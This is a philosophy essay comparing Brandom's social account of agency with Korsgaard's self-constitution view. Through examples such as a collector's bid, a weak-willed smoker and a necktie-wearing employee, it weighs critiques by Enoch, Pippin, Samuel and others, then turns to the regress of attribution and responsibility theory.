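If the principles of practical reason are part of what it is to act, it seems that nobody can act against them. Someone who broke them would not be acting at all, so he could not be acting irrationally or wrongly. It would also be hard to blame him for what wasn't his action, so he would be less responsible the worse he behaved.

Korsgaard's reply, as Garnett presents it, relies on a comparison with houses. A house is something that gives shelter, so anyone building one is trying to build something that keeps out the weather. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house unless it gives no shelter at all. In the same way, an action can be a poor one and still be an action. The comparison works only if conformity to the principles comes in degrees. The argument against particularistic willing doesn't support this, since the only alternatives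 in it are having a principle and being a heap.

Korsgaard therefore says that some principles unify a person better than others. One of her examples is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in to look at a book. Before he finds it, he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, and by then he is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks Jeremy is almost incapable of effective action because he follows each desire as it arises, and each one keeps him from satisfying the one before.

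Garnett replies that Jeremy does have a universal principle, to do whatever he most wants, and follows it all evening. He also notes that someone with much better principles could have had the same evening. If the book was a rare edition that Jeremy wanted to give his father, and Neil was someone whose affection he had long hoped to win, then every change of plan was sensible and he was just unlucky. Garnett concludes that Korsgaard has moved from asking whether a person *has* a constitution to asking how good it is, and that "unity" means something different in the two questions. A republic that deliberately divides power between its institutions, for example, is still fully a state.

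Garnett's criticism is convincing, but it does more harm to Korsgaard's moral theory than to her account of action. She could say that a minimal kind of unity makes a movement someone's action and that a fuller kind makes it a good one. Jeremy's walk would then be his action, and so would a tyrant's crimes. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, discusses a university rector who puts his university at the service of the Nazi party. Such a man, Brown points out, might know that he is failing as a rector and think that being a good Nazi matters more. His orders come from a practical identity he endorses, and they are plainly his. If she took this view, Korsgaard could no longer hope to show that he must be moral simply because he acts.

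Weakness of will, as in the smoker who hates her craving and lights up anyway, is harder for Korsgaard's account to explain. If the smoker treated the craving as a reason, she endorsed it, although she sincerely says that she didn't. If she didn't treat it as a reason, it was a force at work in her, and lighting the cigarette was no more her action than a cramp would have been. Yet lighting it does seem to be her action, since she went out to the balcony, found her lighter and shielded the flame from the wind.

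Korsgaard accepts that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power, and that we don't always do what we have decided to do. So she might say that the action belongs to the smoker to a lesser degree. This fits how people talk when they say that only part of them wanted the cigarette. We would still need to know why the action belongs to the smoker to *any* degree, and the obvious explanation is that she controlled what her hands were doing, whether or not she endorsed the action.

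### Who acts first

Korsgaard says that we make ourselves who we are by acting, which she calls *self-constitution*. This raises the question of who performs the first action. An agent who already exists doesn't need to create herself, but if there is no agent yet, nobody can do the creating. In *Self-constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) calls this the paradox of self-constitution.

Korsgaard's answer, which Chappell (2010) discusses in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, is that self-constitution is a never-ending kind of self-maintenance. A giraffe maintains itself as a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into its own body. Being a giraffe consists in doing this all the time, so there is no complete giraffe before the process starts. A person is likewise always making herself who she is, by acting as a mother or a collector would.

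The comparison with a giraffe explains how an agent maintains itself but not how it begins, since a giraffe gets its first tissues from its mother. People also get their first identities from others, because a small child doesn't choose to be a daughter or to belong to a particular country. Korsgaard accepts this, and adds that it is up to us whether we treat these identities as sources of reasons. But the first time a child treats one as a source of reasons, she can't be relying on an identity she has already endorsed. The most plausible solution is that children's earliest actions are like those of other animals, and that reflective action develops gradually from them. This removes the paradox, provided Korsgaard accepts that some human actions don't come from a practical identity.

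Carlsmith raises a related problem about adults. A businessman who values money and his place at the yacht club meets a social worker and wonders whether he should value what the social worker values. He can't settle this by consulting his existing identities, because he is questioning those identities. More information may not help either, since he may already know more about poverty than the social worker does and still not know how much it should matter to him.

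Korsgaard thinks that behind all our other identities lies our identity as human beings, creatures that need reasons to act and live. Brown explains the argument with the example of a soldier who asks whether she has any reason to be a soldier. She can't answer as a soldier, so she has to answer as a rational human being, and in doing so she shows that she values her humanity. Brown rejects the argument. He thinks people can rationally value their particular identities without valuing their rational agency, and that even if they must value it, their obligations as parents or friends may still come first. The argument also doesn't help the businessman, who would be a human being in either career. However he decides, though, the decision will be his. Carlsmith's problem is whether the businessman can have good grounds for choosing, and people often act without good grounds.

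### Enoch and the shmagent

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) challenges the idea that we can derive norms from the nature of action. Suppose Korsgaard is right that agents necessarily aim to constitute themselves. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a *shmagent* instead, which is very like an agent but lacks this aim. If Korsgaard tells him that his movements don't count as actions, he can say that they are perfectly good shmactions. Enoch argues that a standard built into an activity binds only those who have some reason to engage in it.

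Others, including Paul Guyer, raise much the same objection. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reports that Guyer asks why anyone should care about being an agent or being rational. Guyer thinks Korsgaard will eventually have to say that one of these is simply valuable, which is the kind of claim she hoped to avoid.

Korsgaard replies that we have no choice. Someone who decides to give up being an agent has made a decision, and so has acted. But being unable to stop doing something isn't obviously a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no interest in winning. Korsgaard would say that he can still lose on purpose, for a reason of his own, whereas nobody can look for a reason to start acting without already acting. She is right about that, and it makes the shmagent's question an odd one. But it doesn't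 explain why he should try to be a *unified* agent if he can get by as a rather disorderly one.

Enoch's objection concerns the authority of norms, so someone who only wants to know what makes a motion an action could accept it and keep the rest of Korsgaard's account. But his example also suggests a problem for her account of action. A shmagent at the auction would presumably look at the pictures, compare the prices, and raise his hand when he wanted something. The difference between his raising his hand and his having a cramp seems as great as it is for Vera. If so, the aim of constituting oneself isn't what makes that difference. Korsgaard has to deny that such a creature is possible, perhaps because anyone who compares prices and acts on the result is already unifying himself. That may be true, but only in the minimal sense in which Jeremy was also unified.

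### O'Hagan on psychology and authority

O'Hagan (2004), in *Practical identity and the constitution of agency*, argues that Korsgaard conflates psychological facts about people with the norms that give those facts their authority. Vera's valuing herself as a collector may explain why she keeps bidding, but it doesn't show that she *ought* to, or that collecting should affect how she spends the money at all. Korsgaard holds that a justification has to satisfy the person asking for it, from her own point of view. But if Vera is asking whether to go on caring about pictures, she won't be satisfied to hear that she does care about them. Warmbier similarly concludes that the idea of self-constitution fails to establish the authority of reflection.

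Korsgaard's discussion of the erring conscience in *The Activity of Reason* suggests a reply. Suppose a man sincerely but mistakenly concludes that he ought to do something. Korsgaard thinks there is a real sense in which he ought to do it, because he has told himself to, "even if he should have told himself to do something else". Many philosophers would say that he merely believes he ought to. On Korsgaard's view, the correct answer is what he would have concluded if he had carried his thinking through properly, for instance by checking what he could will as a universal law. It isn't a separate fact that he failed to detect. So Vera's valuing herself as a collector doesn't settle the matter, because she might not go on endorsing it after full reflection.

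This reply separates authority from brute psychology only by basing it on what Vera would endorse if she reflected well, rather than on what she does endorse. An account of action can't rely on that hypothetical endorsement. Whether she raised her arm on Tuesday depends on what moved her on Tuesday, and it would still have been her action even if better reflection would have stopped her. An account of action therefore needs the psychological fact that O'Hagan finds too weak to support a norm. But if Korsgaard relies on that fact alone, she is explaining action by the agent's state of mind and its effects, which is what she criticised in the naturalistic conception.

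### The agent as her own attributor

For Korsgaard, a movement is an action because the agent takes responsibility for it, so in a sense the agent is her own attributor. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007) argues that self-consciousness gives us authority over ourselves and makes us accountable to ourselves. The paper responds to Stephen Darwall, who thinks we must respond to other people's demands to discover our ability to bind ourselves. Korsgaard answers that each of us already makes such demands on herself. When Vera endorses the urge to bid, she gives an order, receives it, and can reproach herself if she doesn't carry it out. On this view, the woman alone on the mountain path needs nobody else to make the raising of her arm an action. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, would replace Korsgaard's account with a social conception of agency.

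In attributing the movement to herself, Vera authorises it, much as the club's vote makes someone its treasurer. She doesn't watch her arm go up and conclude that she must be the one raising it. If endorsement works like this, it is part of what makes the movement an action, not just evidence that it was one.

However, a vote is public and members can check the minutes, while Vera may be mistaken about what she has endorsed. Korsgaard allows for this. She denies that our minds are transparent to us, and thinks we know our own mental states with no more certainty than we know other things. Take a man who says and believes that he lives for his children. Every evening he finds a reason to stay at the office, and he tells himself he is doing it for them. His family may see before he does that what he really values is being indispensable at work. He is wrong about which identity he is acting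 from, and so about why he stays, but staying late is his action whichever identity he is acting from.

People can also be wrong about whether they acted. If a cramp jerks Vera's arm up just as she is about to bid, she may sincerely believe that she raised it. She fully endorses the bid, and it suits her idea of herself as a collector. But her endorsement played no part in raising her arm, just as, in Yeomans's example, my approval of my digestion plays no part in my digesting. If Vera can be wrong about this, then taking the movement to be her own is not enough to make it hers, and her endorsement must also help produce it.

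## Where the two kinds of account disagree, and attempts to combine them

Vera and everyone else in the saleroom can be wrong about whether she raised her arm. Brandom and Korsgaard can both allow for such mistakes, but they disagree about whose attitude matters when nobody is mistaken about the facts. Three ordinary cases show this disagreement.

The table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from each account in three cases. In the first, a bank employee puts on a necktie because his job requires it, though he doesn't value the job. Brandom uses the necktie example to show that a job can give someone a reason that doesn't depend on a desire; the detail that the man doesn't value his job is added here. In the second, a driver brakes at a red light while thinking about dinner. In the third, a smoker who hates her craving lights up anyway.

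| Case | Brandom | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|
| The employee puts on a necktie | An action. He acknowledges a commitment to wear it, and his job gives him a reason whether or not he values the job | An action, but the job alone gives him no reason. His reason must come from an identity he does value, such as being a father with rent to pay |
| The driver brakes from habit | An action. Pressing the pedal is itself the acknowledgement, and "the light was red" would justify it afterwards | An action if she tacitly endorses it, perhaps as a careful driver. Otherwise it is like what other animals do |
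| The smoker lights a cigarette | An action. She thinks she shouldn't smoke, but in lighting up she acknowledges a commitment to smoke | Doubtful. If she didn't endorse the craving, it was a force at work in her, and the action is at best less fully hers |

Both accounts imply, for different reasons, that the employee and the driver act. They differ on whether there was an action only in the smoker's case.

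### A job he doesn't value

On Brandom's account, the rule that bank employees must wear neckties gives an employee a reason to do one thing, wear a necktie, whereas a desire to stay dry supports a range of alternatives. The employee also has reason to comb his hair and leave his clown costume at home, but those reasons come from other rules of the job. Anyone who takes him to be a bank employee and accepts the rule will think he has a reason to wear a necktie, whatever he wants and even if he can't see the reason himself.

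Korsgaard can't accept this, because she thinks a role gives someone reasons only if he adopts its requirements as his own. She will look for another identity that the employee values, and usually there will be one. But he may have put on the necktie only to avoid an argument with his manager. "Someone who would rather not be shouted at" is hardly a description under which a person finds his life worth living. If it counts as a practical identity anyway, almost any motive will, and we learn very little from the theory. If it doesn't count, Korsgaard has to say that putting on the necktie was not fully his action, which is hard to believe given that he retied the knot because the first one was crooked.

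Brandom's verdict is less convincing about the reason than about the action. If we tell the employee to wear a necktie because he works at a bank, he may ask why he should care. We can answer that he will lose his job, but that appeals to something that matters to him. The rule also can't explain why his hands moved as they did unless he took account of it. If he had forgotten the rule and put on the necktie because it was a present from his daughter, his colleagues could still say that he had a reason to wear one, but the rule wouldn't be why he wore it.

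### Braking without thinking

Brandom can explain the driver's braking more easily, since he doesn't require any reasoning to come first. Pippin similarly says of norms in general that once a practice exists, people "see" what to do and needn't bind themselves to it again each time. Englander (2024), in *Autonomy and Habit*, defends Hegel's view that habit is how agents make things their own. The driver had to remind herself about red lights when she was learning, and the rule is arguably more her own now that she doesn't have to.

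It is less clear that a practical identity contributes anything here. A person who takes no pride in her driving still brakes at red lights, and her braking seems no less her action than that of someone who values herself as a careful driver.

A passenger's habit is a problem for both accounts. He has driven for forty years, and when he sees the red light, his right foot presses the floor where the brake would be. If the driver acknowledged a commitment simply by pressing the brake, Brandom needs to explain why the passenger didn't acknowledge one by pressing the floor. The passenger's movement also fits his idea of himself as a careful driver. Brandom can say that no reasoning could have led the passenger to press the floor, since he knows there is no pedal, and Korsgaard can say that he wouldn't endorse it. But people sometimes do pointless things on purpose. The driver is different because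 she would have kept her foot off the brake if she had noticed a lorry close behind her, whereas the passenger's foot moved even though he knew there was no pedal.

### A craving she disowns

The smoker is the hardest case for Korsgaard. She could reply that the smoker chose to let the craving win. According to Garnett, she holds that whatever results from choice is an action, so lighting the cigarette would be an action after all.

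In *On giving oneself the law*, a chapter of *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, Pippin (2008) argues that Korsgaard has no stable account of such cases. One of her examples is a man who believes an injection will save him from a deadly disease but refuses it because needles terrify him. Another is Tex, a character from a Western, who begs his comrades not to amputate his leg even though he will die if they don't. Korsgaard says that fear is making Tex irrational. She also says that timidity, idleness and depression try to "control or overrule" a person's will, as if these were the same thing.

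Pippin points out that neither way of describing the smoker's lapse makes it a weak-willed action. If the craving *controlled* her will, the lapse was something that happened to her, a breakdown of agency rather than an irrational action. If it *overruled* her earlier decision, she counted the cigarette as worth more than her health, which may be foolish but isn't weakness. Saying that she allowed the craving to control her doesn't help, because allowing it would be something she did. Korsgaard writes that when she fails to make herself the cause of her ends, "I, considered as an agent, do not exist", which leaves it unclear whose failure it was.

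Pippin himself thinks people learn from such moments what they really care about. By begging to keep his leg, Tex finds out how much he fears pain and how committed he is to staying alive. Pippin denies that fear has pushed aside a "real Tex" who would have chosen calmly. He makes a similar point about a professed socialist with a BMW and a villa in Tuscany, whose possessions are better evidence of his ends than his opinions are. This is convincing about the socialist. But the smoker may have thrown away two packets this week and paid for a course of nicotine patches, and she did those things too. Her conduct suggests that she wants both to stop and to smoke, so it doesn't show that either desire is a pretence.

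Englander proposes a less drastic solution. He suggests that when Howard, Korsgaard's example of a man who fears needles, refuses them, this may not surprise people who know him. If so, they can see his fear as an expression of his character and not as an interruption of it. Englander thinks self-determination comes in degrees, so Howard's refusal can lie somewhere between a reflex and a fully considered choice. Smoking could then be partly the smoker's own action even if she doesn't endorse it. But a woman's migraines may not surprise her friends either, and they don't express her character. Englander recognizes that he needs an account of expression, and he takes one from Yeomans's reading of Hegel. If that account works, character explains why smoking is the smoker's own action, and endorsement is no longer central.

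Brandom avoids Pippin's dilemma, because for him the smoker can fail to do what she thinks she should and still act intentionally. If someone asks why she lit up, answering "I hate these things" doesn't show that she did nothing. Her husband, however, enjoys smoking and has never thought of stopping. Both acknowledge a commitment to smoke, and we can ask either of them for a reason, but she would be grateful for a drug that removed the craving and he would be annoyed. Brandom can add that she also attributes to herself a commitment not to smoke. This distinguishes her from her husband, but it doesn't fully capture her feeling that her smoking is less her own than his is his. Korsgaard's theory does capture that feeling, but it risks giving people too easy an excuse, since a man who throws a plate in anger has still thrown it even if he disowns his temper.

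### Who has the last word

Brandom and Korsgaard disagree about whose attitude is decisive. For Brandom, whether the job gives the employee a reason depends on whether the person assessing him takes him to have the job, not on whether he acknowledges it. For Korsgaard, it depends on whether he values himself as an employee, which his colleagues can't do for him. On Brandom's account, the smoker must still answer for the cigarette even though she hates her craving, while on Korsgaard's, her refusal to endorse the craving (if she really did refuse) makes the action less hers.

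But both accounts give a role to the agent and to other people, so it is natural to try to combine them. Brandom requires the agent to acknowledge a commitment before there is any action for others to assess, and Korsgaard accepts that people get most of their identities from others.

### Pippin on giving oneself the law

Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that we are bound only by laws we give ourselves. Pippin asks how someone not yet bound by any law could decide which one to adopt. If she has to choose rationally, reason already binds her, and if she doesn't, her choice is arbitrary. Kantians usually reply that no one is ever in that position, because anyone who acts has already bound herself to the principles of reason. Pippin thinks this reply is on the right track but leaves little of the idea that an individual makes her own law.

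Pippin doesn't dismiss that picture altogether. A chess player who moves his rook diagonally can't defend himself by saying that he released himself from the rules, because he would be contradicting his own agreement to play. But Pippin thinks communities make norms over long periods, much as people made opera without anyone inventing it all at once. A norm fails when so few people acknowledge it that enforcing it is merely an exercise of power.

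Pippin finds support for this in Korsgaard's own work. She says that human identity has been "differently constituted in different social worlds", and that our concept of moral wrongness belongs to the world the Enlightenment produced. Pippin thinks this concedes the whole argument to Hegel. Korsgaard could answer that history supplies the identities while each person still has to accept or reject them. Pippin replies that a modern person who tests modern life by reflective endorsement is using a standard she learned from that life, so the test can't justify it. This is a good objection to treating endorsement as the ultimate source of authority, but a weaker one to treating it as what makes an action someone's own, because the employee can refuse to identify with his job whatever the origin of his standards.

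Pippin insists that people must make their society's norms their own and not merely re-enact them, but he gives priority to the social side. According to O'Connor, Pippin explains self-legislation through institutional norms, although some of his institutions look more like ordinary social roles. Pippin also defines actions as events for which "we may appropriately demand reasons" from people we take to be responsible for them. An agent who has made a norm her own is freer than one who hasn't, but the definition includes only what others may demand of her.

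### Graves's exchange

Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, proposes giving the two kinds of account more nearly equal roles. He starts from a gap in Brandom's account of moral obligation. Brandom says that a person who takes on commitments must eliminate those that conflict. When the commitments are claims about the world, facts about the world constrain them too. Someone who says that a coin is copper has committed herself to its melting at 1084°C, whether she knows it or not. Graves finds no similar constraint on commitments to act. A clever crook may pursue his ends as consistently as a wise person does, and what Graves calls a moral chameleon can avoid every inconvenient obligation by dropping the end that gave rise to it.

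Graves thinks Korsgaard can fill the gap. Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing is meant to show that an agent needs stable principles, which Graves says come from the agent's practical identities. In return, Brandom can explain what having an identity involves. Being a teacher, Graves writes, is "not simply up to me", because a role needs standards that a person can fail to meet, and other people have to confer it. In Brandom's example, someone is a formidable player in a chess club only if players they recognise also recognise them as formidable.

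Korsgaard's contribution to this exchange is less than Graves needs. Her argument doesn't apply to the crook, whose principles are stable. Even the chameleon might escape it by adopting the principle of dropping any end that becomes inconvenient, which seems as universal as the principle of doing whatever one most wants.

Brandom's half is more successful, but it concerns who has a role, not who acts. An impostor may value himself as a doctor though no medical school has qualified him, and the bank employee holds his position without valuing himself as a bank employee. If an action had to come from an identity that the agent valued and that others properly recognised, neither man would act in his role. Yet both do, when the impostor writes prescriptions and the employee ties his necktie. Graves could reply that he is explaining why norms bind us, not what makes a motion an action. His division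 of labour is reasonable for that purpose, since others settle which roles there are and what they require, and the agent's valuing her role explains why its requirements matter to her. But it combines two answers to a question about obligation and leaves the question about action open.

### Samuel's repair

Samuel makes other people part of agency from the start. He agrees with Korsgaard that moral demands would be alien to us if they had no basis in our own agency, but he suspects that her way of providing that basis doesn't account for what we owe to other people. If a woman promises herself to smile at strangers and then scowls at one, she has broken her promise, but she hasn't wronged the stranger by breaking it. Samuel worries that if all duties come from a person's relation to herself, even duties about other people won't be owed to them.

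Samuel therefore keeps Korsgaard's view that to be an agent is to act reflectively on considerations one endorses as reasons, but denies that anyone could do this alone. Korsgaard thinks a person can first step back from her own impulses and then recognise that others can do so too, whereas Samuel thinks stepping back already depends on other people. Suppose a woman thinks an object is ordinary, but sees a member of her religious community treat it as holy. If she regards him only as a detector of holy things, she can attribute their disagreement to a fault in the detector. But if each recognises the other as someone whose judgement counts, the disagreement gives her a reason to question her own judgement.

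People plausibly learn to question themselves this way, but it may not be the only way. A plan that keeps going wrong can also make someone wonder whether to trust her impulses. Samuel says he doesn't have space to argue for mutual recognition on its merits, and defends it mainly by what it would do for ethics.

Samuel's account also doesn't do everything Korsgaard wanted, because he doubts that we can deduce a moral code from mutual recognition any more than from self-legislation. He thinks that recognition develops into different ways of life, as the capacity for language may develop into speaking English or Mandarin, and that these ways of life supply the actual rights and duties. He admits that this will not comfort people who find their society oppressive, because it gives them no standpoint outside history from which to reject that society as a whole.

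For particular roles, Samuel makes the agent's own attitude matter again. People who don't identify with their citizenship, he says, may have only instrumental reasons to obey the law. Presumably the same goes for the employee and his necktie, which is close to Korsgaard's verdict. But other people do help settle *which* action someone performs. In Samuel's example, a stranger wanders into a trial, reaches the witness stand and describes relevant events before the bailiff throws him out. He has spoken, but he hasn't testified, because nobody with the authority to call witnesses called him.

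Samuel uses both elements, but at different levels. Mutual recognition explains how there can be agents at all, while endorsement still explains what an agent does on a particular occasion. This makes his view more stable than one on which others have to approve each movement. He accepts that nobody needs to stand in these relations from moment to moment, so the woman alone on the mountain path can still act. But the smoker is as much of a problem as before, because Samuel keeps the part of Korsgaard's account that made it doubtful whether her smoking was an action.

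He also says that recognising others means giving them authority to "determine one's actions". The courtroom example supports this if it means that others settle what a performance counts as, but not if it means that they settle whether the stranger did anything at all.

At the first level, a capacity theorist can agree that people acquire the ability to reflect through mutual recognition. Samuel makes the stronger claim that recognition is also part of what reflective distance is. This seems circular, because people would then have to recognise one another as agents already in order to be agents. Samuel accepts the circle but calls it virtuous, since by the time people can reflect on their own powers of reflection, they find that they have been recognising one another all along.

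## Does attribution presuppose the agency it is meant to explain?

Samuel's circle is one answer to a problem for any account on which attribution makes a motion an action. Somebody has to do the attributing, and attributing looks like something only an agent could do. The argument goes like this:

1. A motion is an action only if someone attributes it to the one who moved.
2. Attributing a motion to someone is itself an action.
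3. So an attribution takes place only if someone attributes it to the attributor.
4. That further attribution is also an action, so it needs an attributor of its own, and so on.

If someone becomes an agent only when another agent attributes agency to her, the series of attributions has to be endless, turn back on itself, or stop at an attributor whose agency doesn't depend on attribution. Similarly, a club whose only rule was that nobody belongs until a member has admitted her would need an endless line of earlier members, a group who admitted one another in a circle, or founders who needed no admission.

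An endless series of attributions is not a serious option. The auctioneer takes Vera to have bid, his clerk takes him to have accepted the bid, and soon there is no one else in the saleroom to make the next attribution. More onlookers wouldn't help, because each attribution would count only if the next one did, and nothing would make any of them count.

One could deny that attributing is an action. The auctioneer sees Vera's arm go up and finds himself believing that she has bid, without deciding to believe it. But he must know what a bid is, and be ready to drop the belief if he hears that a cramp raised her arm. The series of attributions therefore ends with capacities that nobody attributed to him. Brandom also can't easily deny that attributing is an action, since he regards attributing a commitment as a move for which the attributor is answerable.

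The same difficulty arises if we say that a motion is an action when someone *could properly* attribute it. Nobody then has to actually make the attribution, but we still have to explain what would make it proper. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, points out that taking a reaction to be appropriate doesn't make it appropriate. If we appeal to a second person who approves of the first one's reaction, we have to ask whether her approval was appropriate too.

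### Accepting the circle

Pippin, who treats agency as a status, and Samuel both allow the series of recognisers to be circular. Alice is an agent partly because Ben recognises her, and Ben is one partly because Alice recognises him, so neither has to be an agent before the other. Brandom finds a similar idea in Hegel, that several people's attitudes can together confer a status that none of them could alone.

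Circularity is not always a mistake, since two things can depend on each other. Kiesselbach's example is paper money. A dollar is valuable because people widely value it, meaning they are disposed to exchange it for goods or other notes, and it makes sense for each of them to value it because it is valuable. One person can still be wrong about what something is worth, for example by saying that a new Rolls-Royce is worth only a thousand dollars. Kiesselbach concludes that the circle is in the system of buyers and sellers, not in our explanation of it.

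Traders can give paper money its value because we can describe what each of them does, such as handing over bread for paper, without mentioning value. Similarly, two cards can hold each other up because each was already stiff. Mutual recognition can make Alice and Ben agents only if we can describe what each contributes without already calling it recognition by an agent. Without such a description, two beings who aren't yet agents can't give each other the agency they both lack. But if any response will do, two parrots that squawk "You did that" at each other will be agents. The obvious requirement to add is that Alice and Ben understand what they are saying and can change their minds in response to each other, but these are capacities each of them brings to the exchange.

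### Sanctions without agents

Brandom offers a possible description of what people contribute. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, finds three layers in Brandom's theory. What someone is committed to depends on how people treat her, and treating her as committed means being disposed to sanction her if she doesn't do what she should. Sanctioning is only reinforcement, which means responding in a way that makes a kind of behaviour more or less likely in future. Brandom thinks his theory can include this last layer but doesn't need it. If a slap or a growl can reinforce behaviour without being an action in his demanding sense, the series of attributors can stop there.

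Lauer illustrates this with John Haugeland's thought experiment about a group of early hominids who have no language or thoughts. These "conformists" are born with tendencies to imitate one another and to discourage anyone who behaves differently. Shared habits develop, and the group's reactions sustain them, although none of the conformists has ever thought of a rule or meant to enforce one.

This gives us something like norms without assuming any agents. But Lauer says that nothing in the story so far distinguishes the conformists from hens maintaining a pecking order. The conformists can't all be wrong about what their norms require, because the norms are just whatever they jointly keep up. Any finite stretch of behaviour also fits infinitely many norms, which Brandom calls the gerrymandering problem. Suppose the conformists have always cuffed anyone who lifted an arm during a meal. That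 fits a rule against lifting an arm at meals, but it equally fits a rule that forbids it until next winter and requires it afterwards.

The conformists also face a problem specific to action. If a cramp makes one conformist's arm go up and the others cuff him, their practice doesn't distinguish actions from cramps. If they don't cuff him, they are responding to a difference that existed before they responded. Reinforcement itself seems to depend on that difference, because cuffing someone for lifting his arm may well make him lift it less often, but it won't give him fewer cramps.

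Brandom's scorekeepers are more sophisticated than the conformists, since they can respond to a wrong move by changing what else the person who made it is entitled to do, rather than by hitting her. Lauer points out that this is also true of games. Passing the ball to a running team-mate changes what the players may do next, but it isn't a claim that could be true or false.

He therefore thinks Brandom also needs to distinguish what a person acknowledges from what follows from it according to the scorekeeper. Participants who draw that distinction can't equate being right with agreeing. But critics say that an outside observer would see only that some people's attitudes differ from other people's. The participants would take their norms to be objective, and the observer, on the critics' view, would see that this was an illusion.

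### Already inside the practice

Brandom's fullest answer is that nobody is in the observer's position. He writes in *Making It Explicit* that "we are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons". When we say what someone is committed to, we rely on our own sense of what is correct.

This helps with the gerrymandering problem, because we don't have to extract a norm from bare behaviour, but it invites the charge of circularity. Kiesselbach quotes Gideon Rosen's comparison with the claim that a picture is an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. That claim is true, but the attribution is correct because Vermeer painted the picture.

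Brandom therefore seems to have two bad options. If he describes people's attitudes only from outside, he reduces norms to patterns of behaviour, as McDowell complains. If he speaks of *proper* attitudes, he uses the idea he was supposed to explain.

Lauer thinks there is a third option. We can say what counts as playing tennis without playing it, and we might likewise say what people must do to count as talking without being able to say what they mean. This description isn't a reduction, because it doesn't translate anything they say. To find out what they mean, and what their norms really require, the observer has to "go native" and assess their claims as a participant would. Lauer compares her to someone on a diving platform in the middle of a swimming pool. From there she can see the shape of the pool and patterns among the swimmers that she couldn't see from the water, but she can't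 swim. He thinks we need both points of view, though we can't take both at once.

This is a sensible defence of Brandom's theory of meaning, though Lauer admits that it requires correcting Brandom's own account of where in the book the key argument appears. It helps less with the regress. On Lauer's account, an observer who joins in gains access to objective norms that the players could already access. If so, joining in lets her discover that they are agents but can't make them agents, since they were agents before she arrived. Brandom agrees that the meaning of what people do comes from their own activity and not from the theorist who interprets it. So what they do to one another must make them agents, which returns us to mutual recognition.

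Kiesselbach instead treats the theorist as a participant in the practice she describes. He argues that people's attitudes affect one another in feedback loops that tend to converge, as prices do, and that a claim about what is correct always expresses the speaker's own attitude and so feeds into the loop. Suppose a theorist says that a dollar is worth one loaf. Anyone who thinks it is worth two will hurry to buy her dollars for a loaf each, and she can't refuse them by saying that she was only describing the market. In a small market, her claim may even help to bring the price of a dollar to one loaf.

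Kiesselbach says the same about meaning. Suppose you order water in a restaurant and the waiter brings tea, because he uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99% H2O. If you tell him that "water" in a restaurant means clear water, and he accepts this, your statement has helped to make that the correct use between the two of you.

His model suits some questions about action well. If dealers begin to treat a tilted catalogue as a bid, saying "that's a bid" may help make it one. But the model doesn't suit the question of whether Vera acted at all, because if a cramp caused her movement, nothing people in the saleroom say can change that.

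Kiesselbach also concedes that his defence changes Brandom's project. The original aim was to explain how people come to be bound by norms, but his defence instead describes what we do when we talk about norms. He calls the original question a bad one, and perhaps it was, if it asked for a view of norms from no particular standpoint. But it is still reasonable to ask how Vera's bid differed from her cramp, and a description of how we talk about bids doesn't answer that.

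### Strawson and the order of explanation

Philosophers of moral responsibility have a parallel dispute, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson thought philosophers should stop asking whether determinism rules out responsibility and look at what people do when they hold one another responsible. They resent injuries, feel grateful for kindness and feel guilty about their own wrongs, responses he called *reactive attitudes*. Most of his readers agree that someone is responsible if and only if it is fitting to hold her responsible, at least other things being equal. They disagree about whether she is responsible because it is fitting to hold her responsible, or the other way round.

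Geach showed with his example of the man in the palm tree that being responsible is not the same as acting. But anyone who explains action by responsibility needs the practice of holding people responsible to come first in the explanation. If it is fitting to hold people responsible only because they already are, and they are responsible partly because of what they did, then action helps explain responsibility instead of being explained by it.

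Shoemaker, in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, defends the view that our responses come first, concentrating on blame and the anger that goes with it. He holds that someone is blameworthy because she *merits* anger. He rejects the simpler version, on which people are blameworthy if others are typically disposed to be angry with them, because typical anger can be mistaken and it would be bizarre to tell someone, "I deem you blameworthy because most people would in fact be angry at you." His main argument is that the things we blame people for, from violence to incompetence, have nothing in common except that people merit anger for them. He finds counterexamples to the usual conditions of knowledge, voluntariness and control.

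Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, reply that "I deem you blameworthy because you merit anger" sounds just as odd. We normally say something like "because you stepped on my foot." They also ask what makes anger merited. If people merit anger when they do the sort of thing that triggers it, Shoemaker has returned to the simple view. If they merit it when our sense of anger is working *properly*, he must explain what working properly means, and the natural answer is that it picks out people who are blameworthy.

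In their test case, we all begin to feel angry with severely mentally ill people for what they did. On the simple view, these people would become blameworthy. Shoemaker can deny this by saying that they still wouldn't merit anger. But if no change in our responses could ever affect who is blameworthy, it is hard to see how blameworthiness depends on our responses.

Heyndels and De Mesel suggest that Shoemaker looks for a single unifying feature because he expects too much of definitions. People can pretend to be in pain, but pain behaviour normally implies pain, and someone who didn't know this wouldn't understand what pain is. Knowledge and control may be related to blameworthiness in this looser way. This resembles Hart's idea of a defeasible concept, except that here the conditions concern the agent rather than those who judge her.

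In *Being and Holding Responsible*, De Mesel argues that both sides are partly right, because being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other in different ways. We *justify* holding someone responsible by saying that she is responsible, and we justify that claim by saying, for instance, that she knew what she was doing. But knowledge matters because of how the concept of responsibility arose. People regularly refrained from blaming those who didn't know what they were doing, and this regularity became a rule for using the word "responsible". De Mesel calls this dependence of being responsible on holding responsible *genealogical*. Because it differs from the dependence involved in justification, the account is not circular.

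De Mesel insists that our practices determine what being responsible is, as well as helping us find out about it. Cloud chambers, by contrast, help physicists learn about electrons but don't determine what electrons are. Even if we all began to blame the mentally ill, they wouldn't be responsible in our present sense of the word, though the word might come to mean something else.

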